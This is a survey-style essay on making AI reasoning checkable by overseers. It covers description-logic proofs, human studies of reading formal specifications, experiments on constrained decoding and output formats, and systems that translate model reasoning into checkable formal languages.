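Formal inference exposed these errors by drawing absurd conclusions from them. An incomplete definition of a heart attack might do no harm in a textbook, since any doctor would fill in the rest. The classifier applies the definition exactly as written, so the error shows up in its results, but someone with medical knowledge still has to read those results to notice it.

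A richer language could have caught some of the errors automatically. A set of EL axioms can never contradict itself, so a classifier for plain EL has no contradictions to report. Consider a world with a single individual that fits every concept and stands in every relation to itself. Every description that uses only "and" and "some" covers this individual, so every axiom is true there, including the absurd ones. If editors could also state that nothing is both a foot structure and an abdominal structure, the classifier would find that the arteries of the foot could not exist, and would flag the problem. EL stays tractable with statements of this kind. Anyone who restricts a language to make auditing easier should therefore be careful about removing the means to state what must *not* be true.

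### Four reasonable statements and an absurd conclusion

An editor who notices a wrong conclusion has to find out which of several hundred thousand axioms produced it. Reasoners can help by supplying a *justification*, which Yang, Chen and Sattler (2026), in *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs*, define as a set of axioms that implies the conclusion and would no longer do so if any one of them were missing. A conclusion may have several justifications. Suppose an editor has used the triplets wrongly, and SNOMED CT now classifies the amputation of a finger as the amputation of a hand. The justification might be:

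1. An amputation of a finger is an amputation whose site is a finger structure.
2. Every finger structure is a hand part.
3. Every hand part is a hand structure.
4. Any amputation whose site is a hand structure is an amputation of a hand.

The computer has narrowed the search to four statements, but all four sound reasonable. The first and fourth both use a structure concept where the editor should have used the concept for an entire body part. Correcting only the first would not help, because an entire finger is also a finger structure. The editor has to correct the fourth to remove the conclusion, but the justification doesn't identify it as the one to correct.

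A *proof* adds the intermediate steps. Here it might first derive that every finger structure is a hand structure, and then apply this to amputations. In *In the Head of the Beholder*, Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues ran four studies to test whether people understand the conclusion better when the steps are written out, especially in a format that suits them.

For the first, they interviewed 16 students who knew some logic. Each student worked through four proofs of surprising medical conclusions, such as that amputating a finger amounts to amputating the hand. The proofs were presented as text or as a tree of formulas, in a long or short version. The students rated the short versions as easier in both formats, and their experience with logic made no measurable difference. Some students recognised the faulty medical axiom immediately, without reading the proof. This spoiled the test of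 the proofs, but it also suggests that knowing the subject can be a more effective way to find an error than following the logic.

In the later studies, the researchers replaced medical terms with invented words or letters. One statement read, "Every woal is munted only with luxis that are kakes." They also wrote every statement in English instead of logical symbols so that people without training could take part. In the second study, 101 people decided which statements followed from a set of axioms and which would fit into a gap in a proof. They answered 16 of 24 items correctly on average, with scores ranging from 6 to 23. Someone guessing "yes" or "no" each time would average about 12. Performance on a general test of cognitive ability explained 30% of the variation in scores.

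The third study in *In the Hand of the Beholder* (Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2021) had 173 participants. It compared proofs shown as trees with proofs written as text, and static proofs with interactive ones that readers could unfold step by step. Participants answered questions that tested their understanding, such as which statement could replace a given step or which parts of a summary were wrong. The study found no difference in performance between the formats, but participants preferred the trees in a final ranking. Across all four studies, most people preferred short trees. An overseer who asked users which format they found clearest would have learned their preference, but not how well they understood the argument.

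Specialists don't agree on which proofs are clear either. In a small study reported in *On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies* (2022), ten people who often worked with description logics compared two programs' proofs of the same conclusion. Five found one program's proof easier to understand, three preferred the other's, and two found no difference.

Even producing a short proof can be difficult. A proof's form depends on which inference rules the reasoner uses, and *The Shape of EL Proofs* (2025) compares three sets of rules for classification in EL and closely related languages. According to *Finding Small Proofs for Description Logic Entailments* (2020), determining whether a proof below a given size exists is NP-complete in general, even when the reasoner supplies only a moderate number of possible steps. The problem is much easier if the proof must be a tree, which repeats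 a conclusion each time it is needed instead of referring back to it. Readers also prefer trees, although even the smallest tree may be longer than a proof that states each conclusion once.

### Is a formal statement easier to check by eye?

None of these studies compared a decidable language with an undecidable one, so they can't show whether decidability itself helps readers. They do show that people misunderstand statements in languages that a computer handles without difficulty. One reason is that the formal meaning of a phrase can differ from its usual one, as when people without children count as "parents" of doctors. Notation also matters. In earlier research that Alrabbaa and colleagues summarise, people understood carefully restricted English significantly better than a version of OWL that uses keywords such as "SubTypeOf", which was no more effective than logical symbols.

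The most discouraging result comes from a test of signal temporal logic, a different kind of formal language, in which engineers specify what a robot must do and when. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, had 62 participants play the part of someone approving a robot's instructions for a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each participant saw 30 starting positions with a specification, and had to say whether every plan that met the specification would win, whether some plan that met it would lose, or whether no plan could meet it.

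Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so a person who approved every one without reading it would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to approve, so they were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed the robot to lose, which an overseer most needs to catch.

Presenting the specification as English text or as a decision tree made no significant difference, and neither did its length or depth. People with more experience of formal methods did somewhat better, but the correlation was weak, and they tended to be overconfident. Across all participants, confidence was almost the same for right and wrong answers. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers claiming that temporal logic makes systems interpretable and found that none had tested the claim on people other than the authors.

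The results of this experiment may not apply to description logics, because a specification about every possible sequence of moves is harder to picture than a definition of appendicitis, and participants had to simulate the game as well as understand the formula. But the task is close to what an overseer would do when approving a formal rule for an AI agent, and the results suggest leaving the search for losing plans to a program.

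Language models can take over some of the reading, and a formal language has a clear advantage for this. Yang and colleagues gave several models conclusions from SNOMED CT with a mix of relevant and irrelevant axioms, and asked them to pick out the justification and write a proof. OpenAI's o4-mini, a small model from 2025, produced a fully valid proof for about 74% of the conclusions when half the axioms were relevant. With twenty irrelevant axioms for each relevant one, this fell to about 35%, partly because more of its replies broke the required format. Newer models would probably do better.

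Yang and colleagues also translated the axioms into English. The set of axioms the model selected still overlapped with the correct set by 96% on average, compared with 99% for the formal version. With formal axioms, a program had checked every step of every proof that followed the format. The researchers could not check the English proofs automatically, so they don't report how many were valid.

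## Experiments on output format

A description logic limits what a statement can mean. Developers usually restrict language models in a much shallower way, by fixing the layout of a reply so that other software can read it. The most common layout is JSON, a notation made of labelled fields:

`{"reason": "40 hours at $10 and 5 hours at $12", "answer": 460}`

A program can pick out the number without interpreting any English. Since 2024, researchers have argued about whether restricting output to such formats makes models reason worse, and their experiments measure the effect.

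### How constrained decoding works

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and constrained decoding *masks* the forbidden ones by setting theirs to zero. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, state the rule as a formula equivalent to this one:

`new probability = old probability × allowed ÷ Z`

Here `allowed` is 1 if the grammar permits the token at that point and 0 otherwise. Z is the total old probability of the permitted tokens, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

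Suppose someone asks a model whether a plan is safe, the grammar accepts only "yes" or "no", and the model has three tokens to choose from. Z is then 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5:

| Token | Old probability | Allowed | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.3 | 1 | 0.6 |
| no | 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Well | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The mask doubles the chances of both "yes" and "no". It also removes the model's most likely first word, which might have begun useful reasoning.

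Masking one token at a time can distort longer replies too. Suppose the grammar accepts only "yes" and "no risk". The model starts with "yes" 40% of the time and "no" 60% of the time, but it follows "no" with "risk" only 10% of the time. Without a mask, about 87% of its acceptable replies would be "yes". With the mask, every "no" has to continue with "risk", so "no risk" makes up 60% of the replies. Several research groups assume that this distortion causes most of the harm and have developed sampling methods to reduce it.

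### An answer before the reasons

The dispute began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which compared three ways of getting a formatted answer. The strictest was JSON mode, a setting that makes a model's output valid JSON. A looser method asked for the format in the prompt, and the loosest let the model answer in ordinary language and then convert its answer. Models generally did worse on arithmetic and puzzles under stricter methods. On classification tasks, JSON mode did about as well as the other methods and sometimes better, perhaps because it narrowed the choice of answers.

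Part of the loss came from the order of the fields. When the task was to join the last letters of several names, every JSON-mode reply from GPT-3.5 Turbo put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model gave its answer before writing any reasoning.

Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* for .txt, which sells software for constrained decoding. One of the JSON-mode prompts had told the model to "use the tool" without naming a tool, listing the fields or mentioning JSON. Kurt wrote better prompts and reran three tasks on Llama 3 8B, and structured replies scored slightly higher than unconstrained ones on all three. On the task with the names, structured replies scored 77%, against 73% for unconstrained replies to the same prompt. The company has an interest in this result, but the faulty prompt is in the data that Tam and colleagues published.

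Leaving no room for reasoning limits what a model can work out, however good the prompt is. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves this for grammars that accept only a finite set of replies, such as "yes" and "no". Because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, a model that has to answer immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class that circuits of fixed depth can solve. For example, unless TC⁰ equals a class called NL, which computer scientists doubt, no such model can correctly determine, for maps of every size, whether a map of one-way streets has a route from one place to another.

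If the grammar lets the model write intermediate steps before its answer, the limit disappears. Banerjee and colleagues show that a transformer can then carry out any computation that takes a polynomial number of steps. The intermediate steps in their proof are symbols from a short fixed list rather than English, and each symbol records what a simple computer does at one moment. So in principle, a model can reason in a very rigid notation without losing any computational power, as long as it can write enough of it. But the proof constructs a special model for each computation, and a model trained on ordinary text may be far worse at using such a notation.

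*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) reports that GPT-4o solved 56% of a set of hard competition problems when it could reason freely, but only 17% when it had to answer in a JSON form with just an answer field. Adding a reasoning field to the form raised this to 59%.

### The request or the mask?

Lee and colleagues tested whether the harm comes from asking for a format or from enforcing it. They defined the *format tax* as a model's score when it answers freely minus its score when it must use a format. They gave ten models 500 competition mathematics problems (MATH-500), 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA), 500 logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and a set of writing tasks. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX.

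Each model answered first with no required format, then with a prompt that asked for the format, and then with the same prompt and a mask. Comparing the first two sets of answers shows the effect of asking for the format, and comparing the last two shows the added effect of the mask.

Six of the models had publicly available weights. Testing them on three reasoning tasks in four formats, with and without a mask, produced 144 comparisons with free answers. Of these, 72 showed a statistically significant loss and 4 a significant gain, while chance alone would produce about seven significant results. Losses were most common in mathematics and rare on the science questions.

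Most of the loss in accuracy came from asking for a format, which lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average. The mask raised the share of replies in the correct format from 56% to 92% but lowered accuracy by a further 1.6 points, from 57.3% to 55.7%, compared with 61.5% for free answers. Better sampling methods could therefore recover only a small part of the loss.

Lee and colleagues also found that 71% of the formatted replies were shorter than the free-form ones. Correct answers most often became wrong when the format made a reply much shorter or much longer. This suggests that asking for a format changes how much reasoning a model writes down.

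Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, reached the opposite conclusion about the mask. On 200 grade-school mathematics problems, asking for JSON made little difference to three open models and helped two of them. Enforcing it with a mask lowered the score of Qwen3-8B by 1.2 points, gpt-oss-20b by 4.4 and Llama 3.1 8B by 25.3. Lee and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B and found that the mask lowered its score by only about two points, so the two studies disagree less than it seems. They didn't test Llama 3.1 8B, so their average provides little evidence about models whose scores fall so much under a mask.

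Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, three newer models available only through their developers' services, lost almost no points when the prompt asked for a format. Grok and GPT-5.4 nano improved on the logic puzzles, where the template seems to have made their reasoning more systematic. GPT-5 nano, an older closed model, lost about five points.

GPT-5.4 nano did badly when a grammar enforced any format other than JSON. Enforced XML reduced its accuracy in mathematics by 59 points, because the model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Given an identical prompt and grammar, GPT-5 nano scored 87% and GPT-5.4 nano 30%. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained the newer model on enforced JSON and that the skill didn't carry over to other formats. A model that copes with JSON may therefore not cope with a new notation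 designed for AI reasoning.

### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

Richer instructions and worked examples left most of the loss in place. Separating the reasoning from the formatting removed most of it. Lee and colleagues tried this in two ways:

- In the *two-turn* method, the model answers in ordinary prose, and a second request asks it to rewrite that answer in the format. This significantly improved 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and made 2 significantly worse. It roughly doubles the number of tokens.
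- With *thinking* switched on, the model writes a hidden chain of thought before the formatted reply. This improved 43 combinations and made 11 worse.

The two-turn method was less effective for writing. Asking for LaTeX made the prose worse even after the researchers stripped out the markup. The two-turn method recovered only part of the lost quality, and thinking didn't fully restore it either.

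Banerjee and colleagues had already combined the two stages in one reply. Their program, CRANE, lets the model write freely until it produces an opening marker, then applies the grammar until the closing marker, after which the model writes freely again. In one problem, the model has to write a formula for the price of hiring a vehicle when some of the hours are free. With the grammar applied from the start, a model wrote a syntactically valid formula that was wrong. Reasoning freely, it found the right formula but made a syntax error. With CRANE, it wrote the right formula in valid syntax. On a set of such problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 38% right with CRANE, compared with 29% both with the grammar applied throughout and with free reasoning.

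*Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) describes a similar method, in which a trigger token switches on the constraint after the model has reasoned. A valid format is then guaranteed only if the model finishes reasoning before it runs out of tokens, as *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) points out for its own two-phase method. Otherwise, the model never reaches the constrained part and leaves an empty answer.

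The remedy works because it leaves the reasoning unrestricted. The final answer is neatly formatted, but the reasoning behind it is as hard for an overseer to check as before. If a second request is also used to fill in a "reason" field, that field contains a rewritten account of work the model has already finished.

### When a mask cannot lower accuracy

In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove that masking the answer is harmless if the prompt, the reasoning and the acceptable format are the same with and without the mask, and the correct answer fits that format.

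Suppose the correct answer consists of T tokens. Without a mask, the model's chance of writing it is the product of the probabilities of those tokens. The mask permits all of them, so it only divides each probability by the value of Z at that step:

`masked chance = unmasked chance ÷ (Z₁ × Z₂ × ... × Z_T)`

No Z is greater than 1, so the chance of the correct answer can't fall. It rises if the mask removes even one possible token along the way.

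In the example of the plan, if "no" is correct, the mask raises its chance from 0.2 to 0.4. The proof treats a correct answer in the wrong format, such as "Well, no", as an error, so it doesn't count the loss of such replies. The mask also doubles the chance of the wrong answer, from 0.3 to 0.6. An overseer might therefore prefer the unmasked model, since half of its replies visibly break the format and a program can send them back.

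Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models with and without masking, keeping the prompt and format the same, and found that masking consistently matched or beat unmasked decoding. The most reliable gains, of up to 17.4%, came from masks that also included information about the task, such as that the answer must have exactly four letters. Like Lee and colleagues, they attribute the harm from reasoning inside JSON mainly to the prompt.

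There is no such guarantee when the constraint applies to the reasoning itself. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- If the constraint excludes every line of reasoning that leads to the correct answer, along with that answer, accuracy falls to zero.
- If it permits only reasoning that ends in the correct answer, accuracy is perfect. To write such a constraint, a designer would already need to know which reasoning works.
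- If it permits some good reasoning and some bad, accuracy may rise or fall. Almost any constraint that someone could write in practice is of this kind.

In one experiment, forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step", a very mild constraint, generally helped on mathematics problems, but Qwen3.5-4B did 6.6% worse on a set of competition problems. If one sentence can either help or hurt, nobody can predict from theory alone what happens when a model must write each step in a form that a program can check.

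### Spare capacity

Fan gave four models 100 hard competition problems and a long JSON form, with fields for the known values, the approach, each step and its verification:

| Model | Free reasoning | Long JSON form |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 34.3% |

On easy problems, JSON changed the scores by at most four points. The length of the instructions explains little of the drop in scores, because Haiku scored 80.7% when given similarly detailed instructions to write the same content in prose.

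Haiku's low score with JSON was mostly due to the token limit. Nearly half of its JSON replies reached the limit of 2,048 tokens, and when Fan quadrupled the limit, its score rose to 84%. In Verma's experiment, a token limit lowered the score for free reasoning instead. Qwen3-8B appeared to score only 27% because it reached the limit before giving its answers. GPT-4o-mini, however, lost 28 points without ever reaching the limit.

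Fan concludes that formatting competes with reasoning for a model's limited capacity, and that models with spare capacity don't suffer. Sonnet and Haiku were equally accurate when they reasoned freely, but on the problems both solved, Sonnet typically needed 94 tokens and Haiku 665. The contrast between the two models is less certain than it appears in the table, because Sonnet scored only 60% and 63% in two later reruns with the long form. Fan attributes those scores to changes in the provider's service. Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model, fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on another set of competition problems, but the difference of seven problems was not statistically significant.

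The length of the form also matters. Haiku did no worse with a short JSON form that had a single field for reasoning, which is consistent with its good results in the experiments by Lee and colleagues. A proof language that requires a justification at every step would be closer to the long form.

Very small models can lose accuracy even with short forms. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. Enforcing a form with only an answer field raised the share of valid replies from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. A model with 3 billion parameters lost 15 points. SmolLM2, one of the small models, improved because its JSON was so poor without enforcement.

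Training also affects how much format constraints reduce performance. *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, by Schall and de Melo, compared 11 models and found that constraints often helped base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, while instruction-tuned models often did worse on tasks that required them to generate text. *GrammarRL* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning under a grammar improved constrained output by 9.8 points on average across three tasks. Some of the loss may therefore come from a lack of training under constraints. In many situations there may be no loss at all, since *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, by Fan, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

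### Mistakes that fit the format

Ray also asked a small model to turn 200 requests for meetings into calendar entries. All its replies were valid JSON whether or not software enforced the format, but the share of correct entries was 91.5% without enforcement and only 48% with it. One request for a 30-minute meeting became a valid entry for 180 minutes, which a calendar program would have accepted.

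This result seems to contradict the proof by Nguyen and colleagues, probably because the proof's conditions didn't hold. If every unmasked reply had fit the enforced grammar exactly, the mask would have had almost nothing to remove. Either the grammar was stricter than the validity test, for instance because it fixed the order of the fields, or something else differed between the runs.

Enforcing a format also does little to help a model choose the right action. Verma tested whether models called the correct software tool with the correct details. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B already wrote valid calls, and enforcing the format didn't change how many were correct. When no available tool was suitable, Mistral still made a call more than half the time.

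The choice of notation can, however, affect how many mistakes are visible. Ahmed, Dunaev and colleagues (2026), in *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong*, trained two small models to convert pizza orders into six notations that all carry the same information. They counted *silent errors*, which are replies that a program can read but that don't match the order. For a pizza with extra cheese and pepperoni, two of the notations look like this:

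`p 1 +cheese pepperoni`

`pizza 1 extra cheese pepperoni`

With the larger model, silent errors made up 4.5% of replies in plain words, 8.3% in the symbolic version and 14.9% in JSON. Plain words also produced the most correct orders, and more of the failures were visible, since 4.6% of replies were unreadable, compared with 0.3% in JSON. Much of the improvement came from negation. In plain words, "no onions" is written as a customer would say it, while the other formats use a special construct or symbol.

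This is a small gain in checking, because the program can detect malformed replies and refusals but can't tell whether the reasoning in a well-formed reply is valid. A JSON "reason" field can contain any English sentence, and putting a sentence in a field doesn't give a program a way to decide what follows from it. If the example at the start of this section said "5 hours at $15" and still gave the answer 460, it would be valid JSON.

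None of these studies compared how many errors overseers caught when the same reasoning was written in free prose and in a restricted form. The measured losses in performance are also incomplete, because JSON can still express anything a model could write in prose. A language without "or" or "not" might reduce performance far more, and the losses measured with JSON can't be used to estimate how much.

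## Experiments that put reasoning steps into a checkable language

Like the designers of description logics, other researchers have restricted what a model's statements can mean, not only their layout. In their experiments, a language model writes facts, rules or steps in a small formal language, and an ordinary program draws the conclusions or checks them.

### A refund policy as rules

Ramírez and Alvarez (2026), in *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models*, define a language of this kind for models that run on a laptop. A translated problem consists of a finite list of named things, their types, some facts, if-then rules, constraints and a question. Suppose a shop has this refund policy:

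1. A customer can return a full-price item within 30 days of delivery.
2. A customer can return a faulty item within 90 days of delivery, even if it was in a sale.
3. The refund goes to the card that paid for the item.
4. Staff may also give a refund if refusing one would be unreasonable.

In a language like theirs, the first three sentences become three rules, where `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and":

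```
refundable(X)   :- full_price(X), days_since_delivery(X, N), N <= 30
refundable(X)   :- faulty(X), days_since_delivery(X, N), N <= 90
refund_to(X, C) :- refundable(X), paid_with(X, C)
```

The types limit X to the items on the shop's list, C to the cards on its list and N to whole numbers from 0 to 365. If a customer returns a faulty lamp after 45 days, the second rule makes the lamp refundable and the third finds the card. An auditor can trace the refund to the rules and facts behind it.

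The language leaves out two features of first-order logic that could keep a solver running forever. One is function symbols, which build new names out of old ones. With a function called `replacement`, a rule that the replacement for a refundable item is also refundable would produce `replacement(lamp)`, then `replacement(replacement(lamp))`, and so on. The other is open-ended quantification, which allows statements about things not on the list. Without these features, a shop with 100 items and 100 cards can have at most 100 conclusions of the form `refundable(X)` and 10,000 of the form `refund_to(X, C)`. The solver must eventually stop because it applies the rules only until they produce no new conclusions.

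The fourth sentence is hard to translate. Someone could write `refundable(X) :- unreasonable_to_refuse(X)`, but no rule defines when a refusal is unreasonable. A person or a model has to decide that for each item and enter the decision as a fact. The solver processes the term only as a name, like the undefined primitives in NIKL, and the formal record omits the judgement that an auditor would most want to examine.

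The program Ramírez and Alvarez tested is much narrower than this example. It only puts up to seven things in order, by trying every possible order (at most 5,040).

### Translating the whole problem

Ramírez and Alvarez gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 120 ordering puzzles from a public collection. The model answered 31.7% correctly on its own. When it translated the puzzles into formal statements and a solver worked out the order, the score fell to 27.5%. They then added a program that compares each formal statement with its source sentence and repairs simple mistakes, such as two items in the wrong order. This raised the score to 93.3%.

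The comparison with unaided reasoning isn't fair, though. Even when the prompt asked for a step-by-step solution, the model could write only 128 tokens and was told to keep its reasoning to one short sentence, while a translation could run to 1,024 tokens or more. The experiment therefore shows that a solver beats a model that had little room to reason.

Translation didn't always help, even against this weak baseline. On problems with rules about whole groups, such as "all data tasks come before all model tasks", Qwen scored 82% with translation and repair and 85% without them. Phi-4-mini-reasoning, another small model, scored 4% with them and 18% without.

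Ni, Xiao and Liang (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents*, because both of their methods had ample room to reason. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 203 short logic problems from FOLIO, a collection based on Wikipedia. Each problem has premises and a conclusion that is true, false or uncertain given those premises.

In one condition, the model reasoned step by step and chose a label. In the other, it translated the problem into a program for a solver called Z3, which runs two tests:

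- If the premises contradict the *negation* of the conclusion, the conclusion is true.
- If the premises contradict the conclusion itself, the conclusion is false.

If Z3 finds neither contradiction, the label is "uncertain". When a program crashed, the model could try to repair it, up to three times.

Translation raised the score from 73.89% to 86.70%, a gain of 26 correct answers. Twenty of these came from the 61 problems with a false conclusion. With chain of thought, the model had got only 27 of those 61 right, so it often missed that the premises ruled out a conclusion. The improvement is encouraging for oversight because an overseer often needs to know whether a plan contradicts a rule.

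The FOLIO result is weaker evidence for restricting the language, because the improvement came from using a formal language and a solver, not from making the language decidable. FOLIO problems use first-order logic, which is undecidable, and Ni and colleagues stopped any run that reached 60 seconds. Apart from any runs that crashed or timed out, nothing distinguishes the 27 wrong answers from the 176 correct ones.

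### Naming a rule for every step

Perrier (2025), in *Typed Chain-of-Thought*, had GPT-5 solve arithmetic word problems from GSM8K, a school-level collection, in steps that each name a rule. One problem describes a raspberry bush with 6 clusters of 20 fruit and 67 single fruit:

```
Compute-Mul:  6 [count] × 20 [count] = 120 [count]
Compute-Add:  120 [count] + 67 [count] = 187 [count]
Therefore:    187 [count]
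```

A program checks that each step has the right kind of inputs, that the units agree and that a chain of valid steps connects the numbers in the problem to the answer. It would reject adding dollars to a count. But it would accept 6 + 20 + 67 = 93, which adds clusters to fruit, because both are counts.

The test can also reject a correct solution. In another problem, a man spends $500 in May and $60 less in June. The model labelled the 60 as a count instead of an amount in dollars, so the stricter version of the test rejected its correct total of $940.

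The looser test requires a connected chain and valid inputs in at least 30% of the steps. The stricter test raises that threshold to 80% and also requires consistent units in at least 80% of the operations. Tightening the test raised the share of accepted attempts that were correct from 87.2% to 91.6%, but lowered the share of the 199 questions with at least one accepted attempt from 70% to 56%. The system answers each question by majority vote among its accepted attempts. It declines to answer if there are none, which happened for 59 questions under the looser test and 87 under the stricter one.

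After the vote, the stricter test was no more precise than the looser one. The published scores imply that 139 of 140 answers were correct under the looser test and 108 of 112 under the stricter one. The figures for single attempts are also hard to interpret, because they add up to 1,200 attempts, but three attempts at each of 199 questions would make 597.

Perrier compares the looser test's overall score of 69.8% with the 19.6% that GPT-5 scored when it gave only an answer. An answer-only score is a poor baseline for measuring how much accuracy is lost by restricting reasoning. *Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, an older model, solved 95.0% of GSM8K problems with an ordinary chain of thought. If GPT-5 would have done at least as well on these 199 questions, the restriction lowered its score by at least 25 points.

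Some of that loss may have had causes other than the language. Only 41% of the attempts that failed the looser test had the right answer, which is surprisingly low for GPT-5 on school arithmetic. Perrier also mentions that replies were often cut off. Rigidly enforcing the grammar lowered the overall score further, to 48.9%.

Perrier also compared the typed solutions with the model's reasoning in prose. All the operations matched in 43% of cases, but fewer than half matched in 19% of cases. A valid typed solution may therefore be quite different from the reasoning it is supposed to represent.

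### Rejecting contradictions during a puzzle

Usmanova, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SymStep*, restrict a model to one small claim at a time. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol own a cat, a dog and a fish, one each, and the model writes:

`DEDUCE: Alice, pet, Cat`

A program called a propagator keeps a table of the pets each person could still have. It removes the cat from Bob's and Carol's entries. If the model has already ruled out the dog for Bob, only the fish remains, so the propagator assigns the fish to Bob and the dog to Carol. If a claim conflicts with the table, the propagator rejects it and the model tries again.

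The propagator checks claims against the table but not against the puzzle's clues. If one clue is that Alice has no dog and the model's first claim is that she has one, the propagator returns "Correct deduction accepted". Usmanova and colleagues acknowledge that the propagator guarantees only consistency, but an auditor reading the log would see a false claim labelled as correct.

Claude Haiku solved 12 of 14 hand-made puzzles with this method, and all 14 when the propagator also gave hints. On 35 puzzles from a public collection, it solved 28 without hints and 34 with them. With an ordinary chain of thought, it solved none of the 49 puzzles.

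Haiku's score of zero with chain-of-thought prompting is hard to believe, because it solved two of the easiest hand-made puzzles, which have only three people with two attributes each, when it answered without reasoning first. It also solved all 15 problems from a law-school admission test that way. Usmanova and colleagues admit that their program for reading final answers failed on the wordier replies of Claude Sonnet, which also scored zero with ordinary prompting. Chain-of-thought replies are wordy too, so a similar fault may have affected Haiku's score. SymStep avoids this problem by taking its answers from the table.

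The comparison with Logic-LM is also unreliable because it left out the system's refinement step. Logic-LM, a 2023 system, has a model translate a whole problem for a solver and uses the solver's feedback to refine the translation. Usmanova and colleagues asked the model only once for a complete Z3 program, and this version solved none of the 14 puzzles. Ni and colleagues used a similar method but let the model repair its programs, and it did well. The failure may therefore be due to the missing repairs rather than to translating the whole problem.

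Most of SymStep's benefit seems to have come from the hints. After each accepted claim, the propagator can point the model to the open question with the fewest remaining options, such as whether Blake's drink is coffee or juice. In tests on six puzzles, each run three times, the model solved every puzzle with hints alone and 72% with checking alone. It rarely contradicted itself but often got stuck without hints. In a sample transcript, some hints list only one option, which gives away that part of the solution.

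The restriction lowered Haiku's accuracy on 35 algebra problems from 89% with chain of thought to 66% with SymStep without hints. Adding hints brought accuracy back to 89%.

### Checking prose after it is written

A developer can avoid this loss by letting the model reason in ordinary prose and then translating its reasoning. Liu and colleagues took 43,652 steps that Llama 3.1 had written while solving 500 competition mathematics problems. They had GPT-4o translate each step separately into Lean, and a second model tried up to 16 times to prove each statement. GPT-4o produced 30,809 valid Lean statements, and the second model proved 25,017 of them, or 57% of all the steps.

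A missing proof can mean the step is wrong, the translation is wrong or the prover isn't good enough. Some steps also need no proof, or concern something hard to state in Lean. Liu and colleagues therefore don't reject a solution when a proof is missing. A small neural network converts the pattern of results into a score. They combine this with the score from a model trained to judge steps, and use the combined score to pick the best of five solutions.

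Adding the Lean results improved the choice only slightly. On 500 competition problems, Llama 3.1's score rose from 58.1% with the trained judge alone to 60.0% with the Lean results added, and GPT-4o's rose from 79.8% to 80.4%. Readers can inspect the proofs but not the neural network that weights them.

*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) translates prose reasoning into a partly formal notation in which each step lists the earlier steps it depends on. A program recalculates most of the arithmetic, while a language model judges whether each deduction follows from its stated premises. If a solution fails, the model that wrote it receives a report identifying the faulty step and tries again. After five rounds, the system returns the latest answer even if no version has passed.

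With Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking in every role, this method raised the score on a 2025 mathematics competition from 25 to 27 out of 30. It raised the success rate on planning a robot's route through a grid from 60% to 89%. It also raised the score on stories about family relationships from 36% to 70%, but a method that only prompted the model to check itself with questions did equally well there.

The formal part accounts for little of the improvement in planning. When Zhong and colleagues had the language model do the calculations and constraint checks instead, it still succeeded on about 87% of the planning tasks. But in mathematics, the same change brought the score back down to 25.

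Zhong and colleagues also measured how well VeryTrace finds errors, which matters more for oversight than its effect on scores. On a set of solutions to school arithmetic problems, it accepted 9.7% of the flawed ones and rejected 11.4% of the sound ones. They give no figures for a model judging the same solutions in prose, so it's unclear how much the translation helped.

### What a certificate covers

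A certificate is useful only if it covers the claim that matters. *ProofSketch* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2025) tested three small models on 300 problems from ProofWriter, a collection of short theories with questions. A program first derives every fact that follows from the theory. The model then writes an answer with a few supporting claims, such as "Erin is big", and the answer is certified if all the claims are among the derived facts.

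Mistral-7B received certificates for 84% of its answers, but only 52% were right, so at least 96 of the 252 certified answers were wrong. The program checks the claims but not whether they imply the answer. A model can correctly state that Erin is big and then give the wrong answer about whether Erin is kind.

The experiments differ just as much in what they do with reasoning that fails a check:

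| Experiment | Model | What was checked | How much passed | What happened to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramírez and Alvarez | Qwen3-4B | whether some order satisfies the translated puzzle | 98% of 120 puzzles, after repairs | no valid answer |
| Ni and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | whether the premises contradict the conclusion or its negation | no separate certificate | labelled "uncertain", or recorded as an error |
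| Perrier | GPT-5 | rules, inputs and, in the stricter test, units | 70% or 56% of 199 questions | no answer |
| Usmanova and colleagues | Claude Haiku | consistency with earlier claims | no separate certificate | the model tried again, up to a limit |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 | a Lean proof of each step | 57% of 43,652 steps | used as evidence in a score |
| Zhong and colleagues | Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking | arithmetic, constraints and deductions | not reported | up to five rounds, then returned anyway |
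| Sheshanarayana and Magar | Mistral-7B | whether the supporting claims follow from the theory | 84% of 300 answers | returned without a certificate |

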